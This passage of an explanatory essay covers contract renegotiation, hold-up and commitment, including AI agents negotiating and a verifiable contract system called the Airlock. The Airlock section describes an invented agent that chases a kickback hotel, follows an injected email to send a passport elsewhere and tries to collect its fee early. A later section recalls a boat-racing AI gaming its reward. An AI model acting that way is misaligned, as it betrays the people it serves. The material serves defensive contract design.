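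The most surprising results came when the seller named the price instead of the buyer. A renegotiable option, which was supposed to encourage investment, stopped sellers from making an investment they made without it. With no contract, every seller adapted the unit, asked for about 22 and got it. With the option, no seller adapted the unit, because the buyer could insist on having an adapted one for 15. That would leave the seller with 7, while a seller that left the unit plain could ask for about 10.

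The uniform results come from a very narrow setting. Each pair of agents met once, and one side made a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. They couldn't send each other messages or lose a reputation. Even when they weren't told the deal was a one-off, they had no later deals to protect. The 96 scenarios are versions of the same game, so they show that the result holds when the wording changes, but they are weaker evidence than 96 different tests would be. The human figures come from a separate laboratory with its own incentives, so the gap between 67.2% and 0% is only a rough measure of how people and AI agents differ. Still, a firm that sells to an agent like these shouldn't count on the agent's sense of fairness to protect money the firm has already spent.

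### Investments that a contract can protect

Renegotiation doesn't always ruin a contract's protection. Much depends on whether the investment benefits the party that makes it or the other side.

In an invented example, a seller has to make a unit worth 22 to the buyer. Making it costs 14, or only 2 if the seller first spends 8 on tooling, so the tooling saves 12 for a cost of 8. With no contract, a buyer that names the price can wait until the tooling is in place and offer slightly more than 2, so the seller doesn't invest. Now suppose a court will make both sides carry out a sale at 15. The seller earns 15 − 2 − 8 = 5 with the tooling and 15 − 14 = 1 without it. If the buyer demands a lower price, the seller can insist on the agreed sale, so it buys the tooling.

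The contract works here because the savings are in the seller's own costs, so the buyer can't take them. The same contract fails in the adaptation game because the seller gets 15 whether or not it adapts.

Edlin and Reichelstein (1996), in *Holdups, Standard Breach Remedies, and Optimal Investment*, extend this to deals where nobody knows in advance how many units the buyer will need. Suppose the bicycle maker orders 10,000 brackets and later needs only 6,000. The shop can still claim its profit on all 10,000, so its tooling pays off even on brackets that nobody should make, which encourages it to spend too much on tooling. If the bicycle maker needs 14,000, the two must bargain over the extra 4,000. The shop then has to share what its tooling saves on those brackets, which encourages it to spend too little. Edlin and Reichelstein prove that the parties can choose a contract quantity at which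 the two effects balance on average, so the investing party spends the right amount. The result holds whether courts order the parties to perform or make them pay the other side's lost profit. It is harder to achieve when both parties invest.

The seller must also be willing to enforce the contract. Edlin and Reichelstein point out that the contract doesn't affect the bargaining if neither party would sue, and they suggest setting a price at which one party would want to sue.

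In Nöldeke and Schmidt (1995), *Option Contracts and Renegotiation*, the seller has the option to deliver or not, and the payment depends on which it chooses. A court needs to verify only whether the seller delivered. Nöldeke and Schmidt show that this contract can produce both efficient investment and efficient trade without any special rules for renegotiation.

The machine shop's dies are this kind of protectable investment because they lower its own cost of making the bracket. If a court will enforce the order at $5, the shop can refuse $3.01 and deliver the brackets. Enforcement would protect the shop less if it had spent the $12,000 redesigning the bracket to suit the bicycle maker's frames, and no court could tell a good design from a bad one. The bicycle maker would get the benefit of the design, and the shop would be owed $5 a bracket whether the design was good or bad.

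Hausch and Che (1999), in *Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting*, studied "cooperative" investments, which benefit the other side. They found that if the parties can't commit not to renegotiate, a contract has no advantage over waiting to bargain until after the investment. Itoh and Morita (2011), in *Formal Contracts, Relational Contracts, and the Threat-Point Effect*, explain that when an investment benefits only the other side, this result holds however the parties divide the gains from bargaining. When the investor also benefits, it holds if each party's share of those gains falls within a middle range.

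Other economists dispute how general this result is. Lyon and Rasmusen (2004), in *Buyer-Option Contracts Restored*, argue that an option held by the buyer can be enough to prevent hold-up if the buyer can still use it after bargaining fails. Suppose the buyer in the adaptation game offers 1 while its right to buy at 15 remains open. If the seller refuses, the buyer gains 7 by using the option and nothing otherwise, so it uses the option. The seller knows this, so it can safely refuse the 1 and collect 15. According to Itoh and Morita, Wickelgren later replied that hold-up returns if delay is costly and the bargaining can go on long enough. Evans (2008), in *Simple efficient contracts in complex environments*, found that an option that never expires can generally support efficient investment, even in the setting that Hausch and Che studied, though bad outcomes remain possible.

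In Yao and colleagues' experiment with AI agents, a buyer that declined the renegotiable option lost it for good, so their 0% result doesn't apply to an option that stays open. Designers of marketplaces for agents could require an option to stay open until any new offer has been accepted or refused. An experiment could easily test whether this makes sellers adapt.

Who completes the sale may also matter. Watson and Wignall (2010), in *Hold-Up and Durable Trading Opportunities*, give the example of a designer who creates a logo for a health-care company. The company completes the deal by putting the logo on its website, which it will pay to do only if the logo is good, so an option can reward the designer for good work. But if an advertising agency designs a poster and puts it up on its own billboard, the agency completes the deal and gets the same payment whether the poster is good or bad,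 so an option generally can't give it enough reason to invest.

### Bargaining power and repeated dealing

In Yao and colleagues' games, one side always had all the bargaining power, but in most real negotiations the two sides share it. Suppose there is no contract and the seller can get a share α of whatever the unit is worth to the buyer. An adapted unit then sells for 22α and a plain one for 10α, so adapting brings in an extra 12α, which exceeds the cost of 8 only if α is more than two-thirds. If they split the value evenly, the seller gains 6 in revenue for a cost of 8 and still doesn't adapt. Sloof (2006), in *Price-setting power versus private information*, found the same general pattern in experiments with people, who invested more when they had more power to set the price.

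The seller is also in a better position if it can sell elsewhere. Itoh and Morita calculate the price as αv + (1 − α)m, where v is what the unit is worth to the buyer and m is what the seller could get for it elsewhere. With an even split, the seller adapts if doing so also raises the price it could get elsewhere by more than 4. *Contract Renegotiation in Agency Problems* reaches the related conclusion that options protect an investment when the investment strengthens the investor's own bargaining position enough to outweigh the hold-up. The machine shop is unlikely to benefit this way, because nobody else wants its dies.

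Companies still make such investments for years without being held up. Itoh and Morita cite A.O. Smith, which for more than 50 years bought expensive equipment to make car frames for particular customers such as General Motors. They also describe Japanese carmakers' close suppliers. On average, 30.6% of these suppliers' equipment spending was specific to a single carmaker. The suppliers and carmakers negotiate regularly rather than fix prices in formal contracts to protect that spending, and a supplier that does good work gets better jobs later.

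The adaptation game can show how much future business this takes. Suppose that after each sale, the same two parties trade again with probability δ. The buyer promises to pay 8 for each adapted unit, which just covers the seller's cost, and the seller will never adapt again if the buyer breaks the promise. The buyer gains 22 − 8 = 14 from each sale while it keeps its promise. If it breaks the promise, it saves 8 today but gains only 10 from each later sale, when it buys plain units for almost nothing. It therefore loses 4 in every later sale, for an expected total of 4δ/(1 − δ). This loss is at least 8 if δ is at least two-thirds, so even an opportunistic buyer would then pay.

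This calculation assumes that the seller can recognise a buyer that cheated it. A company can easily replace its agent, so sellers would do better to keep records on the company than on the agent.

Written contracts can make informal promises easier to keep. Itoh and Morita show this for investments that make a product harder to sell elsewhere, such as printing a customer's logo on pens. Suppose another customer would pay 5 for a plain batch but only 1 for a printed one, and printing costs 8. Without a written contract, the buyer has to promise 13 to make printing worthwhile, but once the seller has printed the pens, the buyer can get them for 1, so it gains 12 by breaking its promise. If a written contract fixes the price at 5 and the buyer promises a bonus of 8 on top, it gains only 8 by refusing to pay the bonus. A buyer that would lose 10 in future business by cheating would break the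 promise of 13 but pay the bonus.

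## What goes wrong if a commitment can never be changed?

The firm option worked in Yao and colleagues' games because the rules stopped the buyer from reopening the deal. Outside a laboratory, the two sides need a commitment device to do that. A court can make a buyer pay for a breach, but only afterwards, and a lawsuit costs more than many small deals are worth. Software can prevent some breaches, and in October 2026 Ciliberto and colleagues published a detailed design for doing so.

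### A contract that an agent cannot break

In their main example, a family's AI agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The two sides sign a contract in a formal language that a computer can check. While the contract runs, the agency's agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, including fees. It may send the passport only to one consulate and book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The family places 300 euros in escrow as the agency's fee. The agency gets this money if its agent proves that it has booked all three nights and that the consulate has granted the visa. The family gets it back if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass.

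The agency's agent works inside a sealed environment called the Airlock, which holds the passport and the escrow. To affect the outside world, the agent must ask the Airlock to run a tool, such as one that books a room, and attach the required proof. The Airlock determines what the agent has to prove, so the agent can't substitute an easier statement to prove.

Let C be the set of situations that respect the contract, and let v be what the agent can see. For every situation s in C that fits v, the agent has to prove that

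- the tool's description allows at least one result s′, and
- every result s′ that it allows is also in C.

The proof must therefore cover facts the agent doesn't know and answers it hasn't received. For a booking, much of this is arithmetic. If the agent has already committed b euros and the room could cost up to q, it must show that b + q ≤ 2,000. The Airlock records the q euros before it sends the payment instruction, so a hotel that charges late can't push the total over the budget. The agent can still spend as it likes within that limit. A rule of at most 600 euros a night would also protect the budget, but it would block three nights at 900, 500 and 500 euros, which total only 1,900.

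Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the system with an invented session in which the agency's agent misbehaves. It first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock blocks the booking. The agent asks for a rating from the contract's "expert", a language model with a prompt that both sides fixed at signing, and gets a 5. It asks again and gets the same 5, because the Airlock has stored the answer. It then books the Hotel Aurora, rated 8, for 900 euros. Later it reads an email, supposedly from the visa office, with a new address for the passport. It tries to send the passport there, and the Airlock blocks that too. The agent also fails to collect its fee while the visa is pending. Once the consulate has granted the visa, the agent proves that it has finished the job and the Airlock pays the agency,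 a payment the family can't veto.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold throughout the contract, even if the agent is malicious. But their proof assumes that the Airlock works as designed, that the tool descriptions cover everything the tools can do, and that the Airlock's records match the world. The records could stop matching if, for example, a hotel confirmed a room and later cancelled it.

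The system also can't make anyone work. An agent that does nothing breaks no clause, and the family gets its 300 euros back after 30 days. If the bicycle maker put $50,000 in escrow on these terms, it couldn't avoid paying for sound brackets, but the machine shop could still decide not to make them.

The standard contract in this design can end in only three ways. It is void if the conditions for starting it don't hold, for example because the escrow never arrived. Otherwise, the agent settles it by proving that it has reached the goal, or the Airlock terminates it when a condition written in advance is met, such as the deadline passing. Ciliberto and colleagues describe no procedure for amending a running contract.

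Suppose the family's daughter breaks her leg on day 5 and the family no longer wants to travel. If the agency is willing to release the family, its agent can stop work, but the 300 euros stay locked up until day 30. If the agency refuses, its agent can keep booking rooms within the budget and collect the fee when the visa arrives. Even if both sides would agree to move the trip by a month, the contract still requires the original three nights. They could have avoided some of this trouble by having the contract end if both sides signed a cancellation, since the Airlock can terminate a contract on any condition that a program can test.

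### Enforcing the wrong terms

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes an ideal that economists call a complete contingent contract, which specifies what follows from every action in every possible state of the world. Real contracts fall short of this ideal because people can't foresee every event, writing down the ones they can foresee takes time, and some facts are impossible to prove to a court.

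Their example is a promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday. Neither side means that the farmer must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas, but the promise doesn't state these exceptions. Between people, law and custom fill in such gaps. A program that releases $200 when 100 pounds of peas arrive will pay even if they are rotten. Ciliberto and colleagues admit that their system has the same weakness. A travel contract might require a flight and a hotel but omit the requirement that their dates and destinations match, and the agent could then prove that it had completed a useless trip.

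Agents may be especially good at finding these gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recall an AI system that OpenAI rewarded for scoring points in a boat-racing game. It learned to circle the targets collecting points and never finished the race. A supplier's agent paid for proving delivery has a similar reason to look for the cheapest product that counts as peas.

One party may also leave a gap in the agreement on purpose. A farmer whose field often floods may not ask for a flood clause, because asking would reveal the floods to the buyer. Or an agent might propose clauses that look harmless but favour its own side.

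Ciliberto and colleagues suggest using other AI agents, which they call formalizers, to draft the clauses, explain them in ordinary language and search for bad outcomes that the contract would allow. Before signing, the family could then see an example trip with a flight to one city and a hotel in another. This should catch many drafting errors, but it can't supply information that nobody has yet. For that reason, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note, parties sometimes leave a contract incomplete on purpose, expecting to renegotiate when they know more or to have a third party fill the gap. Software that enforces only the original terms rules out both options unless those terms include a procedure for them.

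Stored judgements can also cause problems. The Airlock keeps the expert's first rating so that an agent can't ask repeatedly until it gets a better one. But a hotel might have written its description to win over the language model, and the Airlock would then keep an undeserved rating of 8. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that the contract should state what new evidence would justify reconsidering a judgement.

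### Locking in demands and threats

In the travel contract, both sides agreed to the same terms. Agents might instead commit separately and discover too late that their commitments conflict. Suppose two AI agents are dividing a resource worth 100. Each can hand its bargaining to a program that will accept nothing less than 60, but must choose before seeing whether the other has done so. If both do it, their demands add up to 120 and neither gets anything.

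An agent that stays flexible gets 40 if its opponent has locked in its demand and 50 if it hasn't. An agent that locks in gets 60 if its opponent stays flexible and nothing if both lock in. If the opponent locks in with probability p, locking in yields 60(1 − p) on average and staying flexible yields 40p + 50(1 − p), so locking in is better whenever p is below one-fifth. If both agents reason this way and neither can commit first, the game has an equilibrium in which each locks in with probability one-fifth. Each then gets 48 on average, and they destroy the whole resource one time in 25.

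Being able to back down would prevent that loss, but an opponent has little reason to yield to a demand that an agent can easily drop. An agent that sees the other's commitment in time has to settle for 40, so each has a motive to commit before checking whether the other already has. Researchers have proposed ways to soften such conflicts, called safe Pareto improvements, that leave every side at least as well off as it would otherwise have been, however it would have bargained.

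A binding device also makes threats more believable. Suppose the machine shop has made the brackets and threatens to scrap them unless the bicycle maker pays an extra $10,000. The bicycle maker can probably ignore this, because the shop would lose its $50,000 sale. But if the shop has put the brackets in a warehouse where a program that the shop can't stop will scrap them at midnight unless the money arrives, the bicycle maker has to take the threat seriously. If a fault keeps the program from detecting the payment, it will scrap the brackets even though the bicycle maker has paid.

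*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay by a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that promises to cooperate will usually be easier to make credible than threats. Someone who wants to trade has a reason to help check the other side's commitment, whereas the target of a threat would rather not hear about it. Threats carried out by simple automatic devices are the exception, because outsiders can easily understand such devices, and they are better suited to destruction than to complicated trades. The essay's example is nuclear deterrence, where unforeseen details such as unusual weather have nearly caused mistaken launches.

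A system like the Airlock weakens the essay's reassurance because it would also make complicated threats easier to verify. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that binding commitments can strengthen threats or help agents coordinate against outsiders. They suggest that certain contracts might need extra approval or public disclosure before an Airlock will run them.

### When a community rewrote the ledger

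In 2016, thousands of people had to choose between enforcing bad code and breaking a promise not to interfere with it. Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared ledger that many independent computers maintain, and it also runs programs that hold and pay out money. One of these programs, The DAO, was an investment fund with more than 18,000 investors and nearly 12 million ether, Ethereum's currency.

On 17 June 2016 an attacker began emptying The DAO. Ethereum's co-founder Buterin (2016) explained the same day, in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re*, that the attacker was exploiting a function that let investors split off into a new fund. By calling the function again while it was still running, the attacker could collect ether many times over. But the money went into an offshoot of The DAO, and the attacker couldn't withdraw it for at least another 27 days or so.

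According to BitMEX's *Revisiting “The DAO”*, the attacker took about 3.6 million ether. On 21 June a group of volunteers used the same flaw to move about 8.1 million more to safety. Both the thief and the rescuers used a function that the program allowed anyone to call, so nothing in the program distinguished between them.

Developers proposed to freeze the money without reversing any transactions. The computers running Ethereum would reject any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or its offshoots, giving people time to decide what to do next. Szilágyi (2016), in *DAO Wars*, wrote that people disagreed about how to fix the problem and even about whether there was one. On 28 June someone found a critical flaw in the proposed freeze, and the developers abandoned it.

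That left a "hard fork", a change to Ethereum's rules that would move the ether by rewriting the ledger. The Ethereum Foundation said of the choice that "no decision is the right one" (Wilcke, 2016, *To fork or not to fork*). It polled ether holders online to decide whether its software would adopt the change by default, and 87% were in favour at the last count in Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done*. On 20 July the fork moved about 12 million ether into a recovery program, where investors could exchange every 100 DAO tokens for one ether. *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) reported that about 85% of miners, who ran the computers that added new entries to the ledger, followed the new version.

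Some of the others kept the old ledger going under the name Ethereum Classic. In their declaration of independence, they recalled Ethereum's promise of applications that "run exactly as programmed" and adopted the principle that "Code is law". They complained that the developers had rushed the change and relied on an unrepresentative vote after calling it unofficial. They also said that exchanges and thousands of users had lost tokens because the developers hadn't stopped people from copying payments from one version of the ledger to the other. Critics also pointed out that some influential supporters of the fork had put their own money into The DAO (Fortune, 2016).

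The attacker had a weak claim to the money, because Traynor's rule about offers that look like mistakes would count against someone who must have known that the investors never meant to give their money away. But the objectors were mostly defending their own reliance. They had built on Ethereum or bought ether because they believed no majority could rewrite the ledger, and after July they knew one could. Ethereum had made that promise to everyone who used it, so the DAO investors could not release Ethereum from it on behalf of the others.

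The split gave the objectors a partial remedy, because they could continue on a ledger where the promise still held. By September 2016 that ledger's currency was worth $119 million in total, and the thief still controlled about 5% of it. Two firms arguing over 10,000 brackets don't have this remedy, because they can't each keep the version of the deal they prefer.

### Leaving room for change

The DAO's investors got their money back largely because of a waiting period that was an ordinary part of setting up a new fund. It stopped the attacker from spending the ether while everyone else argued. The fork came 33 days after the theft, just before a deadline on 21 July.

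In a commercial contract, a delay between announcing a change and putting it into effect protects money the other side hasn't spent yet. If the bicycle maker gives 14 days' notice on 20 March, the machine shop can avoid paying for metal and labour and start looking for other work, but it can't avoid paying for the dies, which it has already bought. A delay long enough for the shop to finish the brackets and get paid would protect that money too, but the bicycle maker would then have little use for its right to leave.

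Either side could abuse a delay. The bicycle maker could announce a change it doesn't want and offer to withdraw it in return for a discount. The shop could respond to a notice by rushing to spend more and then asking for compensation. A long delay also lets errors continue, so the family would have to wait two weeks to stop the agency's agent from booking rooms in the wrong city.

A quick pause followed by a slower decision would help with that last problem, much as the abandoned Ethereum freeze was meant to. But anyone who can freeze $50,000 can also use the freeze to pressure a supplier that needs the cash into accepting worse terms, so the contract should limit how long a pause can last and how often each side can use it.

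An **expiry date** protects people from commitments that no longer serve their purpose. Without one, the family's 300 euros could stay in escrow forever if the agency's agent stopped pursuing the deal. But the paying side can use an expiry date to avoid paying. If the bicycle maker's escrow expires on 30 June, the bicycle maker could put off inspecting the brackets until July and get its money back. The shop should ask for a later date, or for a term that releases the payment if the bicycle maker doesn't inspect the goods in time.

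Expiry can also bring back hold-up. If the order ran out on 15 March unless both sides renewed it, the bicycle maker could demand a lower price five days after the shop had the presses refitted. An expiry date is safest when it falls after the other side has had a fair chance to earn back what it spent.

A **named arbiter** can deal with events that nobody wrote down, such as the hurricane in the pea contract. This arrangement is the most flexible, but it also creates the most opportunities for abuse. One side might bribe the arbiter, or the arbiter might have a stake in the result, as critics said of the fork's supporters. If the arbiter is a language model, the two sides will compete to write whatever persuades it. Arbitration may also be expensive. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* concludes that a shared system for judging whether agents' commitments are sincere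 might need far more computing power than the agents themselves and cost more than it saves.

The contract can reduce the danger by limiting the arbiter to a few decisions. For the brackets, the arbiter might be allowed to pay the shop, refund the bicycle maker or divide the escrow between them, but not to send the money anywhere else. The DAO rescue gave a curator broader discretion over money that didn't fit the simple exchange of tokens for ether. Much of this kind of money was still there almost ten years later, and in January 2026 more than 75,000 unclaimed ether from the recovery went into a fund for Ethereum's security under a board of seven curators, according to Gitcoin's *TheDAO Security Fund*. Even if this use is a good one, a contract should also settle what happens to money that nobody claims.

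**Conditional terms** give nobody any discretion. The travel contract already has one, a refund if the consulate refuses the visa. Such a term protects both sides against a particular event, as long as neither can cause it or fake it. The family with the broken leg might cause a refusal by missing a visa interview and get its 300 euros back, even if the agency had done all its work. A digital signature wouldn't prevent this, because it can show that a message came from the consulate but not why the consulate refused.

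A term that cancels the bracket order if the bicycle maker's largest retailer goes bankrupt is fairly safe, because the shop can check the court records. If the term instead cancels the order when the bicycle maker "no longer needs" the brackets, the bicycle maker decides whether it applies.

Conditions can also make clashing demands less destructive. Each agent dividing the resource of 100 could instruct its program to demand 60, but to accept 40 if the other side has also locked in 60. If both do this, they each get 40 instead of nothing. But an opponent that knows about the condition can lock in 60 unconditionally and be sure of getting it.

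A bicycle maker that wants the freedom to leave for reasons the shop can't check will probably have to pay for it, for instance through an exit fee. Courts sometimes excuse a party that made a genuine mistake, but a program will do so only if the parties have given it a test for mistakes or a way to refer the question to a person. Buterin advised developers to keep the value in most contracts below about $10 million until they had better tools for finding errors. He made an exception for systems whose users could easily agree to rewrite the ledger if something went wrong.

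## Is a change harmless when both parties agree to it?

If the parties could make any change they both agreed to, the family and the travel agency could have moved their trip by a month, as both wanted. Either party could refuse a worse deal, but a seller that has spent its money may consent to almost any price. Such a rule can do damage even when neither side is under pressure and both gain from the change, because if people can predict that they will later agree to drop a term, the term stops influencing what they do now.

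### Flat pay after the work is done

Fudenberg and Tirole (1988), in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts*, study an employer who can't see how hard a worker tries and so pays her more if the project succeeds. In an invented example, the project succeeds three times in four if she works hard and one time in four if she doesn't. She dislikes risk and values a payment of w dollars at √w. Working hard subtracts 4 from that value. She could earn a safe $100 elsewhere, which she values at 10.

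The employer offers the worker $256 for success and $64 for failure. If she works hard, she gets ¾ × 16 + ¼ × 8 − 4 = 10. If she doesn't, she gets ¼ × 16 + ¾ × 8 = 10. She is therefore just willing to take the job and work hard, which costs the employer $208 on average.

Now suppose she has worked hard, but nobody knows yet whether the project succeeded. The uneven pay can no longer affect her effort and only exposes her to risk. A flat $200 is worth 14.1 to her, compared with 14 for the uneven pay, and saves the employer $8 on average, so both would accept it. But a worker who expects this offer doesn't try, because she expects to get $200 either way.

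Fudenberg and Tirole prove that no contract open to this kind of renegotiation can guarantee that a worker will work hard. If the employer were sure that she had worked hard, it would offer her flat pay. A worker who expected that offer would have no reason to work hard, so the incentive remains only if the employer is unsure whether she did.

Suppose the employer lets the worker choose between the gamble and a flat $100, which suits her if she has slacked. The employer would like to make the gamble safer for hard workers, but then slackers would choose it too, unless the flat pay also rose. Raising the flat pay to $102 costs $2 for each slacker and saves about 59 cents on each hard worker. Small changes like this save money overall once there are more than ten hard workers for every three slackers. The original terms therefore stay in place only if she works hard with a probability of at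 most 10/13, or about 77%. Paying $324 for success, $100 for failure and a flat $144 would raise that limit to 80%, but this is worth the money only if success is very valuable. The probability can describe one worker choosing at random, or a group of workers who differ slightly, and privately, in how much they dislike effort.

Fudenberg and Tirole suggest that this could help explain why executives' pay often ignores how the firm does after they retire, and why defence contractors give limited warranties on equipment whose durability takes years to judge. The machine shop could face the same problem. If part of its payment depended on how many brackets cracked within a year, the two firms might prefer to replace that part with a flat sum on delivery, and a shop that expected this would take less care.

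Whether an agreed change is harmless depends largely on who proposes it. *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation* (Wickelgren, 2003) notes that Fudenberg and Tirole's result assumes the employer makes the new offer, and that Ma and Matthews reached the opposite conclusion when the worker makes it. An employer may reasonably suspect that a worker who asks for flat pay has not worked hard. A contract between agents could therefore bar the side paying for performance from proposing new terms until the results are known.

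### Punishments that both sides would cancel

Firms that trade repeatedly can enforce promises without a court by threatening to stop cooperating. Suppose the machine shop and the bicycle maker trade every month. The shop chooses good or cheap metal, and the bicycle maker pays on time or late. The table gives their monthly profits in thousands of dollars, with the shop's first.

| | Bicycle maker pays on time | Bicycle maker pays late |
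|---|---|---|
| Shop uses good metal | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Shop uses cheap metal | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm earns more by cheating, whatever the other does, but both earn more if neither cheats than if both do. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a dollar earned next month.

Suppose each firm threatens to cheat forever if the other cheats once. A firm that keeps its word earns 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which equals 3/(1 − δ). A firm that cheats earns 5 now and 1 in every later month, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping its word is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, or δ ≥ ½.

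But if the shop does cheat, both firms face 1 a month when they could have 3. The bicycle maker's agent could propose forgetting the breach and starting again, and the shop would agree. A shop that expects to be forgiven gains 2 by cheating and loses nothing afterwards, so the threat no longer deters it. Ray (2006), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, traces the paradox to the players' ability to keep negotiating. After agreeing to cooperate, they can still agree to overlook a breach.

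Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, propose a test for whether a threat can survive renegotiation. It applies to plans that neither player could gain by departing from alone, whatever has happened so far. Such a plan is *weakly renegotiation-proof* if none of the futures it prescribes after different events is strictly worse for both players than another. Bernheim and Ray independently proposed the same condition under the name "internal consistency". The threat to cheat forever fails the test because both firms would prefer the future the plan prescribes when nobody has cheated.

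A punishment can survive renegotiation if the injured side profits from it. Suppose that after the shop cheats, it must supply good metal for one month while the bicycle maker pays late, and then both go back to cooperating. The bicycle maker earns 5 in that month instead of 3, so it won't agree to skip the punishment.

We can check whether this deters cheating by comparing only two months, because everything after them is the same. The shop earns 3 + 3δ if it keeps its word and 5 + 0 if it cheats, so δ must be at least ⅔. The shop must also be willing to accept its punishment. If it uses cheap metal again during that month, it earns 1 instead of 0, but the punishment starts over and it gives up the 3 it would have earned the month after. It therefore accepts the punishment if 3δ ≥ 1, which is true whenever δ is at least ⅔.

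The threshold rises from ½ to ⅔ because the punishment is short. A two-month punishment would lower the threshold to a δ of about 0.58. According to Farrell and Maskin, van Damme showed that in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation can survive at the same discount factors with renegotiation as without it. They point out that this is unusual, because few games let one player punish the other so harshly while doing well itself.

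In other games, renegotiation makes cooperation harder. Farrell and Maskin calculate that two firms competing on price can share the full monopoly profit only if each gets at least almost a third of it. In their version of stone-paper-scissors, no cooperation survives. Both results rely on the part of a general theorem that shows certain outcomes can't survive renegotiation. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) reports that later researchers found an incorrect or missing step in the proof of the other part, which shows that certain outcomes can.

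In an example from Ray, a lender threatens to make a borrower who defaults use the next loan for a less profitable project. The lender earns the same interest either way, so it has no reason to withdraw the threat. The more rounds of lending remain, the larger the loans this threat can support, until they become too large for the worse project to absorb. Carrying out the threat would then cost the lender interest too, so both sides would cancel it, and the lender can safely offer only the small loan it would have made without the threat. Lending can therefore collapse from time to time even though nobody has defaulted.

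The test is called weak because it compares a plan only with itself. A plan in which both firms cheat every month passes, since it contains nothing better to switch to. Farrell and Maskin's stronger version also rules out a plan if, at any point, both players would prefer another plan that passes the weak test, but in some games no plan meets that standard. The weak version is still useful for choosing penalties. A boycott hurts both sides, so they will be tempted to call it off, whereas a fine paid to the injured side gives that side a reason to insist on it.

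### Outsiders who relied on the deal

So far, only the two parties to the agreement have had anything at stake. Suppose the bicycle maker no longer needs the 10,000 brackets because its largest retailer has gone bankrupt. It offers the shop $25,000 to cancel the $50,000 order. The shop has spent $12,000 on dies, so it ends up with $13,000 instead of the $8,000 it expected to earn. The bicycle maker saves $25,000, and both agents agree. But a coating firm has spent $10,000 on a larger oven because it expected to paint the brackets.

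If the coating firm only heard about the order, it took a risk by relying on a deal between others. It has a stronger complaint if the two firms showed it the order to persuade it to buy the oven. Even then, it has no say under the usual rule on release, because the bicycle maker made its promise to the shop. The coating firm should ask for its own promise before it buys the oven, so that the other two need its consent to cancel.

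Economists have studied a similar problem in agreements that firms make to influence a competitor. In a model by Brander and Lewis, a firm borrows heavily so that it will produce more. If it produces too much and goes bankrupt, its creditors bear part of the loss, so its shareholders are willing to take the risk. A competitor that sees the debt expects the higher output and cuts its own.

Fulghieri and Nagarajan (1992), in *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments*, model two firms that can each quietly buy back their debt just before deciding how much to produce. Overproduction lowers the combined value of the shareholders' and creditors' claims, so the two groups can find a price at which both are willing to cancel the debt. Fulghieri and Nagarajan prove that both firms buy back all their debt, each expecting the other to do the same, and produce as much as if they had never borrowed.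 If issuing debt has any cost, neither firm issues it.

The buyback is worthwhile only if it is secret. If the competitor saw the buyback in time, it would raise its output again, and the firm would lose the advantage it had gained by borrowing. Agents could therefore reassure outsiders by agreeing that no change takes effect until it has been public for a set time. That would help a coating firm that was still deciding whether to buy an oven, but a firm that had already bought one would need a right to refuse the change.

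Some debt can survive if the creditors know less than the firm. Suppose the firm learns privately that its prospects are poor. If it tries to buy back all its debt, as a healthy firm would, the creditors will demand too high a price for a firm in its position. It can instead leave some of the debt in place, which shows the creditors that it is doing badly and persuades them to sell the rest for less. The remaining debt still commits it to producing more. Fulghieri and Nagarajan conclude that private information can preserve a commitment that the parties would undo if they had full information.

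The competitor in this model would welcome the end of the debt, because the debt was meant to intimidate it. Outsiders should therefore have a say in changes to an agreement if the parties invited them to rely on it, but there is little reason to preserve an agreement that the parties made as a threat.

When three or more agents share an agreement, some of them can make a new deal without the others. Farrell and Maskin doubt that their definitions suit such cases, because those definitions cover only changes that everyone accepts.

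### Programs that renegotiate with each other

Agents can also agree to renegotiate before they know whether they will need to. When two agents each lock in a demand for 60 of a resource worth 100, they get nothing, although both would have preferred almost any split. By then it is too late to negotiate, so their programs must allow renegotiation from the start.

This is one kind of safe Pareto improvement. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, introduced the idea for people who send representatives to play a game for them. The players jointly change their representatives' instructions in a way that leaves everyone at least as well off, without having to predict how the representatives would have played. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, extend it to programs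 that can read each other's code. Each program has a default way of bargaining and follows these steps:

1. Read the other program. If it isn't built to renegotiate, follow the default.
2. Otherwise, work out what would happen if both programs followed their defaults.
3. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs name the same replacement, one that is at least as good for both sides, carry it out. If they name different replacements, follow the default.

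For example, two assistants are arranging a meeting between two people. The first slot is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its own person's favourite, the meeting doesn't happen and both people get 0. With renegotiation, the assistants can replace that outcome with the third slot.

The same method could replace a war. Suppose two sides would fight over territory worth 100, the first would win 60% of the time, and each would lose 20 by fighting. On average, the first side would get 60 − 20 = 40 and the second 40 − 20 = 20. If they instead agreed to simulate the war and honour the result, they would get 60 and 40 on average. For this to be safe, both sides must first bargain as if failed talks would still lead to a real war. If they know that failed talks would now do less harm, they may hold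 out for more.

**Choosing the replacement** can restart the original argument. Each assistant might propose its own person's favourite slot, and then they still wouldn't meet. DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program list several outcomes it would accept and choose one that is on both lists. They show that, under certain assumptions about what the players believe, neither side loses by accepting a fallback that gives each side the least it could get in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if neither side can do better without the other doing worse. In the meeting example, the fallback gives each side 1.

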